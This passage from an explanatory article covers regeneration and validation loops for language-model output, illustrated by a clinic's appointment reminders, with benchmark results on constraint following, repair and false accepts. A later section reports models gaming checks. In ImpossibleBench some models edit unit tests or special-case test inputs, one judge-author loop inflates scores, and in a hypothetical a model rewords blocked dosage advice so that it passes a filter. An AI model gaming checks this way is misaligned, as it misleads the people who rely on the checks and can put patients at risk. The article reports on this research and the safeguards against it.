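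The model can also be trained on the records of each backtrack to avoid the phrases without the filter, which removes the delay from backtracking. A Gemma model trained this way with a list of 4,000 phrases used them 90% less often, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 59.0% to 56.5%.

The experiments measured style, and the researchers left toxic text to future work. Replacing a cliché fixes the whole problem, but replacing a banned medical term may leave the advice unchanged. If the clinic's model writes "Please take your usual dose beforehand" and the software goes back to "dose", the model might choose "amount" instead. The sentence would then pass the filter and give the patient the same instruction. For terms that usually signal a harmful sentence, it is safer to go back to the start of the sentence or discard the draft. The software should also log each backtrack,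 because the finished text won't show that the model produced a banned word.

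## How well models satisfy and repair several rules at once

A draft has to pass every check before the loop releases it, so joint success, the share of drafts that satisfy all the rules at once, can be low even if the model handles each rule well. If a model satisfies each of five rules 95% of the time and failures on different rules are independent, about 77% of drafts (0.95⁵) pass all five. With ten such rules, about 60% pass.

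### First drafts

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* measured how often 15 models satisfied every rule in a prompt, using 36 kinds of rule. Each prompt asked for a short text on a given topic and set between one and 12 rules. A prompt with four rules might ask for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, no letter "k", and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software drew the rules at random and rejected combinations that no text could satisfy. Ordinary code checked the answers.

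The 15 models satisfied a single rule 70.7% of the time. With eight rules, they satisfied each one 40.7% of the time on average, but met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. With 12 rules, they met all of them in 1.4%. GPT-5.5 was the only model that still met every rule at least half the time with six rules. Twelve models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

The multiplication described above explains part of this decline, but each rule also became harder to satisfy as more were added. The average success rate for a single rule fell by about 8% of its previous value with every rule added. Models almost always wrote the right number of sentences when that was the only rule, but did so in only 54% of answers overall.

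These rules were harder than those in most validation loops. Models avoided a banned word in 90% of answers, whatever else the prompt required, but matched an exact word or character count in at most 15%. The clinic's three checks are easier, so its first drafts should do much better than the benchmark's average.

Multiplying the success rates also gives too low an estimate. The study describes the failures as nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between two rules. But raising each model's average success rate with eight rules to the eighth power gives a mean of about 1.5% across all 15 models, well below the observed 5.7%. Failures cluster because some prompts are harder than others and some rules depend on the same feature. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences also fails a rule that the first letters of its sentences must spell a five-letter word. Developers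 can get a better estimate by running all their checks together on a sample of real prompts.

A low token cap can make a model look worse at following rules than it is. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with a cap of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384, because its written reasoning used up the smaller allowance.

### Failures and passes that mislead

The models broke the banned-letter rule 5,267 times. Many of these failures were not failed attempts to avoid the letter.

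| Where the letter appeared | Failures |
|---|---|
| In the text the user had asked for | 4,022 |
| In a refusal | 989 |
| In a restatement of the rule | 210 |
| Nowhere, apart from an error in handling capitals | 46 |

A refusal such as "I can't write this without the letter k" fails a check that bans the letter k, because the refusal itself contains the letter. Refusals made up about 90% of the banned-letter failures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, while the three Llama models never refused. A regeneration loop that answered such a refusal with "Your text contains the letter k" would be correcting the letter use when the actual fault was the refusal.

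A refusal would cause a worse problem in the clinic's loop. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would pass all three checks and go to the patient, because it is short, contains no repetition and uses no banned term. The software needs a separate check for refusals, which should run first.

Checkers can also be wrong. An audit of an earlier, 30-rule version of the benchmark found that 5,733 of 55,962 recorded failures (10.2%) were doubtful. In about two thirds of these, the model had followed the rule and then added a comment that broke it, such as a note saying it had avoided the letter "j". The benchmark now has models put the final text between markers, and its code checks only that text. Developers can do the same, as long as their software also releases only the marked text.

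Some passes were just as misleading. One rule required a certain number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the answers that satisfied it, the models wrote empty blocks. Another required the sentence lengths to read the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B usually met it by copying its opening sentences in reverse order. In one example, Claude 4.7 Opus wrote seven different sentences and counted the words, but failed because it was off by one word in two places.

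### Blind retries and explained failures

If a model succeeds on 30% of prompts and each attempt is independent, at least one of five attempts should succeed 83% of the time. The benchmark tested this with five attempts per prompt from GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick. Independent attempts would have raised the success rate by up to 51 to 54 percentage points, but the largest gains were 22 to 24 points. The five texts nearly always differed in wording but tended to break the same rules.

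An average success rate doesn't show the difference between easy and hard prompts. If 30 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 70 always fail, the average is 30%, but retries don't help. Each extra draft is also another chance for a bad text to pass the checks.

Asking the model to check and revise its own answer, without a report from the code, raised joint success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Asking for a plan before the answer had no consistent effect.

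In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025) compared blind retries with re-asks. They gave four models 340 sets of rules for short strings such as email addresses, passwords and book numbers. The models had to write a string that satisfied every rule, or say that no such string existed. A Python program tested each string, and a logic solver tested each claim that a set was impossible. If the answer was wrong, the loop called the model again, up to five calls in total.

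The table gives the percentage of the 283 satisfiable sets for which each model produced a valid string.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 66.4 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 25.8 |
| Blind retry | 77.4 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 53.4 |
| Retry with the failed answers shown | 78.1 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 51.9 |
| Retry with the failed answers and the broken rules | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 57.2 |

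Retrying helped every model, but telling a model which rules it had broken noticeably helped only the weakest one. When the Python program was the only checker, DeepSeek-V3 did worse with these explanations (84.8%) than when it retried without them (89.8%). All four models are from 2024, and the strings were short enough that a second guess was often right.

Feedback made a much larger difference for the 57 rule sets that no string could satisfy. GPT-4o identified 29 of them as impossible to satisfy with blind retries, and 53 when the prompt included the failed answers and the rules they broke. Most of that improvement came from showing the failed answers.

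Impossible sets of rules can arise by accident. Suppose the clinic opens a department called the Hill Street Diabetes Centre and requires its name in every reminder, while "diabetes" is still on the banned list. Every draft will fail, and every patient of that department will get the fallback. The 36-rule benchmark included similar conflicts, such as requiring words that contained a banned letter. Models nearly always kept the required words and broke the ban. The clinic could find such a conflict before launch by hand-writing an acceptable message for each department and running it through the checks.

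Chen and colleagues also had the models write the checkers. The Python checkers were almost always right on hand-made test strings, but the researchers warn that the loop will accept a wrong answer if the checker contains a matching mistake.

### Eight revisions with complete feedback

A failed repair can be the fault of the feedback or of the model. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed the first possibility. In their experiment, code listed every remaining violation after each draft, and the same code decided whether the draft had succeeded. They tested 19 models on 480 cases in each of three families of rules:

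- **Exact length:** The text must have a given number of words, between 10 and 500, and include three to five specified words or phrases. The feedback gives the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases.
- **Lexical:** Specified words must appear in the text, sometimes at a particular position or at the end of a sentence.
- **Compositional:** The text must have a given number of sentences, and must also avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length range.

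Every case was solvable, since a human-written text satisfied its rules. The model wrote a first draft and could revise it up to eight times (a retry budget of nine drafts). The table shows, for eight of the models, the percentage of cases solved on the first draft and by the end of the budget.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 | 99.8 |
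| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 → 88.1 | 16.0 → 42.9 | 56.9 → 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

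On exact length, no model solved more than 7.3% of cases with its first draft, so nearly all the success came from repair. Luck can't explain the best results. Nine independent drafts with a 5.2% chance each would produce at least one success 38% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99.6%, so exact feedback was very useful to it. For Qwen3 1.7B, the same calculation gives 1.8%, slightly more than the 1.5% it achieved, so the feedback apparently didn't help.

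A model's size was a poor predictor of how well it repaired text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, solved 79.4% of the exact-length cases, compared with 30.0% for Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. The researchers turned off reasoning mode in the models they ran themselves that had one, so the Qwen3 models might do better in normal use.

Llama also kept its lead when the models revised the same drafts, so better first drafts do not explain it. In a separate test on 240 cases by Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B repaired 84.6% of the drafts written by Qwen3 14B, while Qwen3 14B itself repaired 15.8% of them. A developer could therefore use one model to write and another to repair.

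In a test of single revisions, ten models were asked to lengthen or shorten fixed texts by between one and 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, but about one edit in five left the text further from the target than before. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged in half its edits. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too much when shortening and add too little when lengthening.

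The wording and format of the text given to the model also affected success, so an error message is worth testing as carefully as the original prompt. In a test on 60 cases, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 83% with the standard feedback, 77% with a concise version and 65% with a more structured one. Replacing the model's own chat format with plain text cut its success rate on exact-length requirements from 79.0% to 47.7%.

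The right retry budget depends on the rule. With three drafts, the clinic's budget, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 63.0% of the exact-length cases and Claude Opus 5 solved 71.8%. Both had by then solved at least 99% of the compositional cases, which are closer to the clinic's own rules. Some models were still improving on exact length near the end, including Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 22.9 points after its fourth revision. But when the researchers continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 stopped because the conversation had grown too long.

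### Repeated drafts

The model returned an exact copy of an earlier draft at least once in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. About half of the failed exact-length and lexical runs, and 71% of the compositional ones, ended with the same draft three times in a row, even though the model had just received a correct list of that draft's faults. Other runs cycled through two, three or four drafts.

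Runs that repeated drafts early were less likely to succeed later. Jiang and colleagues compared exact-length runs that were still failing after four revisions, adjusting for the remaining error and other differences. The odds of later success were about 5% as high for runs that had done nothing but repeat themselves as for runs that had never repeated a draft. This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, since a model may repeat itself because it can't solve the case.

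The temperature setting probably contributed, because the researchers used temperature zero for the models they ran themselves, which makes an identical draft more likely. However, when they let three of these models sample at random on 60 cases, success hardly rose for two and fell for the third, so a higher temperature may change the draft without improving it.

### Clearing the conversation

A model may repeat itself because its earlier drafts are still in the conversation. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback.

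In exact-length cases, clearing the history made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Edits also went in the right direction more often, but final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM.

In the other two families, the effect of clearing the history on the chance of a new draft ranged from −61 to +36 percentage points across nine combinations of model and task. The final success rate changed by no more than about six points in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth had only 11 runs.

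Some of the negative results occurred because, when the model repeats its first draft at the first revision, clearing the history recreates the prompt that produced the repeat. This happened in 209 runs, and in 199 of them the model wrote the same text again. Excluding these runs turned a 32-point drop for Qwen3 14B on sentence-length rules into a 13-point rise.

Clearing the history does save tokens. In the earlier cost example, the third call would send 850 tokens instead of 1,200.

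### Changing the approach and stopping

Software can detect an exact repeat by comparing each new draft with the earlier ones, which takes almost no time. A loop could use the first repeat as a signal to try something else and the second as a signal to stop:

```
if draft in earlier_drafts:
    repeats = repeats + 1
    if repeats == 1:
        change_strategy()
    else:
        return fallback
```

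The best change depends on the failure. The software can clear the history if the repeat came after several revisions. If it came at the first revision, the prompt has to change, for example by quoting the faulty sentence and asking for a replacement. The software can also pass the draft to another model, as the test with shared drafts suggests, or it could switch to countdown prompting for an exact word count. None of these studies tested the whole policy, so a developer would have to compare it with a plain retry limit.

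An exact comparison of drafts misses repeats that differ only by a comma, so it helps to track the size of the error too. If three drafts in a row are 40 words too long, the feedback isn't working, even if the wording changes.

Stopping early matters most for weak models. Ministral 8B solved 28.8% of the compositional cases after one revision and the same share after eight, so the last seven revisions used time and tokens without raising the share solved.

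### Protecting the content during a repair

A model can satisfy a rule by removing something the user needed. In the exact-length cases, an output succeeded if it had the right word count and contained a few specified words or phrases. When Jiang and colleagues also required the text to keep every entity in the draft, such as a place or an organisation, Qwen3.7 Plus's success rate fell from 42.9% to 31.3%, because more than a quarter of the outputs first counted as successes had dropped at least one entity. Llama 3.1 70B's rate fell only from 88.1% to 85.2%.

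Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, describe a loop that checks for this kind of loss. The team, at Tampere University in Finland, wanted English reading passages at a chosen level of difficulty. Their code estimates difficulty by averaging four readability formulas, which use features such as sentence and word length to assign a text to an American school grade. Each of five levels corresponds to a range of grades, for example 8 to 10 for level 2. The loop works as follows:

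1. Code calculates the grade of the current passage and stops if it is within the range.
2. If not, code decides whether the model should replace words, restructure sentences or do both.
3. The model makes only that kind of edit and does not rewrite the passage from scratch.
4. Code compares the names, numbers and main keywords in the edited passage with those in the source, and rejects the edit if too many are missing.
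5. Code accepts the edit only if the grade is now within the range or closer to its middle. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another kind.

The loop stops after five unsuccessful rounds. Software, rather than the model, checks whether each passage is good enough, and it stores the measurements behind each decision so that a developer can later see why it accepted a passage.

The fourth step is a content-preservation gate. It calculates the share of the source's names, numbers and keywords that are still in the text and combines them:

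```
score = 0.45 × names kept + 0.35 × numbers kept + 0.20 × keywords kept
```

An edit normally needs a score of at least 0.72, though some small edits need 0.85. Because the score is an average, high scores in other categories can hide a serious loss in one. If a reminder contains two numbers, the date and the time, and an edit deletes only the time, the score is 0.45 + 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.825, which passes the lower threshold. The clinic would do better to require the date and the time separately.

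With a single prompt and no feedback, three models wrote passages in the right difficulty range in 21.1% to 31.6% of cases. Their errors were passages that were too easy at the two easiest levels and too hard at the other three, by as much as 11.6 grades. In the editing loop, three models succeeded in 92.5% to 98.8% of cases, with fewer than two rounds on average. The average content score was 0.92 or 0.93. Each accepted passage used between 8,754 and 19,605 tokens, depending on the model.

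Zhou and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven. In the single-prompt test, the models wrote a passage from scratch, but the loop started with an existing passage, which may already have been close to the right level. Only two models were used in both tests, but both improved greatly, GPT-5 mini from 31.6% to 92.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 21.1% to 98.8%. The study didn't test a loop that regenerates the whole passage, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from limiting the edits.

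The team measured success by the same readability value that the loop was adjusting. No reader judged whether the passages had become easier or harder, so the team calls the result close to tautological as evidence about real difficulty. The result still shows that code and a model together can reliably move a measurable property into a chosen range.

The gate is also limited because it detects missing content but not altered content. In the researchers' example, an edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass because the number is still there. They suggest adding a test for factual consistency, such as one that uses an inference model. Without such a test, the clinic's gate would also accept an edit that changed "take your tablets after the test" to "take your tablets before the test".

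## Why regeneration does not remove errors the checks cannot see

A regeneration loop can fix every fault its checks detect and still release the clinic's reminder with the wrong date. Allowing more retries does not make such errors rarer in the released text, and a short calculation shows why.

### The calculation for blind retries

Suppose every blind retry is independent of the drafts before it and just as likely to be good. Let *g* be the share of drafts that are good, *a* the chance that a good draft passes the checks, and *b* the chance that a bad draft passes. Each draft is then good and passes with probability *ga*, is bad and passes with probability (1 − *g*)*b*, or fails. With a retry budget of *K* drafts:

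```
pass rate:                         p = ga + (1 − g)b
expected drafts, without a limit:  1/p
chance that all K drafts fail:     (1 − p)^K
bad share of released text:        (1 − g)b / p
```

The last formula does not contain *K*. The loop releases a third draft only after rejecting two, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)². This factor reduces the chances of a good and a bad third release equally, so their ratio stays the same. With a larger budget, more requests get an answer, but the share of bad answers does not change.

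*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formulas for the expected number of drafts and the accuracy of the released draft. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the remaining error through Youden's index, which is *a* − *b*. If the index is zero, the checks reject good and bad drafts equally often, and the released text is no better than an unchecked draft.

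### Gross and subtle errors in the clinic's loop

Suppose 90% of the clinic's drafts are good, 6% contain a gross error, such as a sentence repeated many times, and 4% contain a subtle error, such as a wrong date. The checks pass 95% of the good drafts, 2% of those with gross errors and 95% of those with subtle errors.

| Draft | Share of drafts | Chance of passing | Passes per 1,000 drafts | Share of released text |
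|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 95% | 855 | 95.6% |
| Gross error | 6% | 2% | 1.2 | 0.13% |
| Subtle error | 4% | 95% | 38 | 4.25% |

The checks nearly eliminate gross errors. Subtle errors pass the checks at the same rate as good drafts, so there are 22.5 good drafts for each subtle error both before and after the checks. With fewer gross errors in the total, subtle errors make up a slightly larger share of the output.

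The pass rate is 89.42%. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 requests.

| Retry budget | Good reminder | Gross error | Subtle error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 draft | 855.0 | 1.2 | 38.0 | 105.8 |
| 2 drafts | 945.5 | 1.3 | 42.0 | 11.2 |
| 3 drafts | 955.0 | 1.3 | 42.4 | 1.2 |

With three drafts instead of one, 100 more patients receive a good reminder and about four more receive a subtly wrong one. Without the retries, those four would probably have received the fallback and got the right date from reception.

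The developer may not notice the extra errors, because nothing in the log distinguishes the 42 wrong reminders from the 955 good ones. The share of requests with an answer also rises from 89% to 99.9%, which looks like a large improvement in reliability.

Retrying may still be worthwhile. Each round of retries produces about 22 good reminders for every bad one, the same ratio as the first round. Another draft is always worth having if, compared with the fallback, a bad reminder does less than 22 times as much harm as a good one does good. If it does more harm than that, the clinic shouldn't send even the first draft. If the drafts are independent, time and money are the only reasons to stop after three.

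### Why later passes are less trustworthy

In practice, hard requests fail the checks more often, so most of the requests still being regenerated after a few rounds are hard ones. A larger share of the drafts for these requests is bad, so a pass on the third draft is weaker evidence of quality than a pass on the first, even though the checks are the same.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this with a simple model of programming tasks, using figures taken from Llama 3.1 8B's performance on a standard test. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the language model solves them in 87% of attempts. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them in 13% of attempts. The check accepts every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these figures give the following results.

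| Attempt | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Wrong share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 42% | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| Second | 331 | 83% | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| Third | 184 | 97% | 28 | 39 | 58% |

If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is worth making (85 against 61), but a third is not (28 against 39). If a wrong solution does twice as much harm, it is best to stop after one attempt. If it does ten times as much, even the first attempt is not worth making.

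This is a reason to record which draft passed. If the clinic has a nurse review 50 reminders a day, she will probably find more errors by choosing reminders that needed three drafts than by choosing them at random.

### The experiment with unit tests

Stroebl and colleagues also tested real models. Their checks were unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They used two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written a second, much larger set of tests. They used the original tests as the check and the larger set to determine whether an accepted solution was correct. For most models, they used 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

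One accepted solution was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the solution passed.

Weaker models had more false accepts. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families and came mostly from the tasks with the poorest tests. In many cases, a weaker model could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because its accepted solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. The wrong solutions that passed also followed style instructions, such as those on naming and comments, less well.

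Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution a value of 1, each false accept a penalty between 0 and 8, and no answer a value of 0. They ignored the price of computing. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At low penalties, the Code Llama models benefited from many more attempts, because their rate of false accepts rose only gradually. They could not explain this difference between the models.

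The ICLR machine-learning conference accepted the paper for 2026, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Current models solve most of these tasks, so the measured error rates and the best numbers of attempts are out of date. The limit still applies whenever a check accepts some bad drafts, regardless of the model's age, in prose as well as in code.

Other findings may not carry over to prose. A unit test runs the program and checks what it does, whereas a length limit or word list checks only a text's length or wording, so errors in prose probably pass more often than errors in code. The experiment also assumed that the check never rejects a correct solution, but restricted-term lists sometimes reject correct text. It also scored a missing answer as 0, which suits a programming test better than a clinic, where the fallback can still give the patient the right time.

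### Stricter thresholds

Some checks, such as those based on perplexity or similarity, produce a score, and the developer sets the passing threshold. Unlike a larger retry budget, a stricter threshold can change the share of accepted drafts that contain errors, but it also rejects more drafts, so the loop needs more attempts.

An ROC curve describes the choice. For every threshold, it plots the share of good drafts that pass against the share of bad drafts that pass. Dorner and colleagues proved that the best accuracy a loop can approach by tightening the threshold depends on the slope of this curve at its strictest end, where almost nothing passes. The slope, *s*, says how many times as likely a good draft is as a bad one to receive a top score:

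```
highest accuracy = sg / (sg + 1 − g)
```

If 90% of drafts are good and, as the passing score rises, good drafts become 10 times as likely to pass as bad ones, accuracy approaches 98.9%. If good and bad drafts are always equally likely to pass, accuracy stays at 90%, however many drafts the loop rejects. Accuracy can reach 100% only if some good drafts score higher than every bad one.

A developer can't predict this limit from a test with few retries, because the shape of the curve at its loose end is a poor guide to its shape at the strict end. Dorner and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-1.7B solve school mathematics problems and used two larger models to score its answers from 0 to 10. Accuracy was the same with either scorer when there were few attempts per problem, but a clear gap appeared with more attempts.

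They also studied generating a fixed number of drafts and releasing the highest-scoring one, which resembles the ranking in Viola, the Alexa Prize chatbot. Under mild assumptions, accepting the first draft above a threshold is at least as accurate for the same average number of drafts. Both methods approach the same limit, so ranking more candidates does not make up for a weak check.

No threshold for the clinic's length rule would help with wrong dates, which hardly change the length of a reminder.

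### Which requests should get the retries

Some methods divide a shared budget among requests by giving the hard ones more attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among inputs and found at least 13 that do this. The rule works well when the model can solve most of the inputs within the budget. In tests on stored answers to mathematics and programming problems, the best published version achieved at least half of the possible improvement over equal shares on such sets, but at most 13% on hard sets.

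Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *q*. After *k* attempts, the probability that one more produces the first success is *q*(1 − *q*)^*k*. For a third attempt, that is about 15% if *q* is one in three. It is only about 1% if *q* is 90%, because an earlier attempt has probably succeeded, or if *q* is 1%, because the third attempt will probably fail too. Retries help most on requests of middling difficulty, and hopeless requests should get none.

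To apply this, the software needs a way to identify requests that more attempts won't solve. When Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems to allocate attempts, the share of problems solved in the hardest set rose from 14% to about 27%. Without such information, no method did more than 0.3 percentage points better than giving each unsolved problem one attempt in turn.

Even this gain depends on a check that rarely accepts wrong answers. The gain hardly changed when the check rejected 20% of correct answers, but it shrank by about 40% when the check accepted 2% of wrong answers, and at 5% it almost disappeared. When every draft for a request is bad, each new attempt adds another chance of a false accept. If each draft passes independently with probability *b*, the chance that at least one of *m* drafts passes is 1 − (1 − *b*)^*m*. With a 5% false-accept rate and 16 attempts,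 that is 56%.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Bounded Loops* that a leading proposal in the theory of agent software bounds the number of retries but calculates reliability as if each check ran only once. A false-accept rate measured on single drafts understates the risk for requests that the model can't handle.

Bae's results cover repeated attempts at problems with a clear right answer, mostly by older open models, and he makes no claim about new requests from users. A clinic normally has no past results for a patient's question, so giving every request the same small budget is a reasonable default.

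### When the model learns the check

The calculations so far assume blind retries, in which the model isn't told why its output failed. A re-ask tells the model which rule it broke. This changes the odds, because the model can then satisfy that rule without removing the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

Suppose all the clinic's gross errors are drafts with dosage advice, and the error message is "Remove the word 'dose'." The model could delete the advice, or it could write "take your usual tablets beforehand", which passes the check. About 59 of 1,000 first drafts fail this way. If the model rewords the advice in half of them, about 29 patients receive advice that the clinic meant to block. With blind retries, only about one patient in 1,000 would receive such advice.

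This matters only if the rule is a proxy for something else. A text message that must fit into 160 characters works once it fits, provided nothing important is missing, so there is little for the model to exploit.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, measured how far a check's scores can diverge from the quality it is meant to assess. They used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge to revise 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author revised it. People with a background in the humanities then scored every version by the same criteria, without seeing the conversation.

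The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few. When the same model judged each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the repeated exchange caused the inflation.

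Pan and colleagues found the gap mainly when the author and judge could read the same number of earlier rounds, and it was smaller with GPT-4. Both models are old, and a word list, unlike a model judge, can't become more lenient during a conversation. But a fixed rule is easier to satisfy exactly, and the essays show that revision can keep improving the surface of a text after its content has stopped improving.

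*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides newer evidence from programming. It changed the unit tests of existing tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. Any model that passed the tests had therefore cheated. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test input and returned the expected answer only for that input, or that counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly.

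Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. It also made false solutions more likely to pass, raising the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

Zhong and colleagues tested several remedies:

- **Hiding the tests** cut successful cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.
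- **A way out** let the model stop and flag the task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Stricter instructions** told the model to stop if a test contradicted the task. On a simpler set of tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from over 85% to 1%.

Models from 2026 still cheat on these tasks. *The Memory Trap* (2026) collected 5,980 cheating sessions in new runs of the benchmark. When Claude Opus 4.8 had a memory of earlier, harmless sessions, its rate of modifying the tests rose from 21% to 68%. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from 11% to 14%.

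The clinic could use the same remedies. A blind retry doesn't show the model the test, so it suits restricted terms that usually signal harm, while a re-ask suits length and format. The prompt can also let the model reply with a fixed code if it can't write a proper reminder within the rules, and the software can respond to that code with the fallback.

A model can also get past a badly designed check without any ingenuity. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined a catalogue of automated tasks and found 47 checks that passed when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations to law reports on a known list, so it never examined invented cases cited to other reports. Similarly, if the clinic's software only compared each date in a reminder with the booking, a reminder without a date would pass. The software also has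 to check that the right date is present.

### Errors that a re-ask keeps or creates

A re-ask can also preserve an error unrelated to the failed rule. Suppose a draft is 59 characters too long and also has the wrong date. A blind retry produces a new draft, and in the example only 4% of new drafts contain a subtle error. After a re-ask, the model will probably shorten the existing draft and keep the wrong date, because the error message is only about the length.

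The model may also damage a good draft that a check wrongly rejected. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) finds that checking and repairing helps only if it fixes more wrong drafts than it breaks correct ones.

In the clinic's example, the checks flag 45 of the 900 good drafts in every 1,000. If the model introduces a subtle error into one in ten of those 45 when it rewrites them, it creates between four and five new errors. The checks flag only two of the 40 drafts that already have a subtle error, so even perfect repairs would remove only two. The loop still reduces the total number of errors because it catches so many gross ones, but it makes subtle errors more common. The high success rates in the repair experiments don't reflect this risk because they measure only whether outputs follow the stated rules.

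### What does lower the error rate

Retries do not change the share of subtle errors in released text, but developers can lower it by changing the other numbers in the formula. Suppose the clinic adds a check that compares each draft with the booking, catches 75% of the subtle errors and rejects no good drafts. Subtle errors then fall from 4.25% of released text to 1.1%. If the clinic instead keeps its old checks and switches to a stronger model that makes half as many subtle errors, they fall to about 2.1%. The clinic can also make both changes.

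A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. According to *Odds Law* (2026), each independent check multiplies the odds that a released draft is right by *a*/*b*, the share of good drafts it passes divided by the share of bad drafts it passes. The clinic's booking check passes every good draft and a quarter of the subtle errors, so it raises the odds against a subtle error fourfold, from 22.5:1 to 90:1. A second independent check with the same pass rates would raise them to 360:1. The old checks pass subtle errors as often as good drafts, so their ratio is 1 and they don't change the odds.

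Checks are rarely fully independent. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated what happens if they tend to miss the same errors. In the example, half the answers are wrong before checking, each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

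| Checks | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Each added check helps less because the errors that survive the first check are the ones that such checks tend to miss. If some errors pass every check, accuracy has a ceiling. Suppose 10% of the clinic's drafts are bad and a fifth of those would pass every check. Even with unlimited checks that never reject a good draft, about 2.2% of released reminders would be bad.

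Han therefore recommends adding checks that rely on a different model family or source of evidence, rather than more checks of the same kind. A comparison with the booking, for example, uses information that the length, repetition and word checks ignore. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four checkers with independent blind spots lowered the share of errors that reached users from 25% to 14%, but every request needed four checks.

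Running a rule-based check again on the same draft returns the same verdict. A model judge's verdict may vary, and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that taking the majority of several independent verdicts can reduce random mistakes if the judge is usually right about that kind of answer. If it is usually wrong, more verdicts make the wrong result more consistent.

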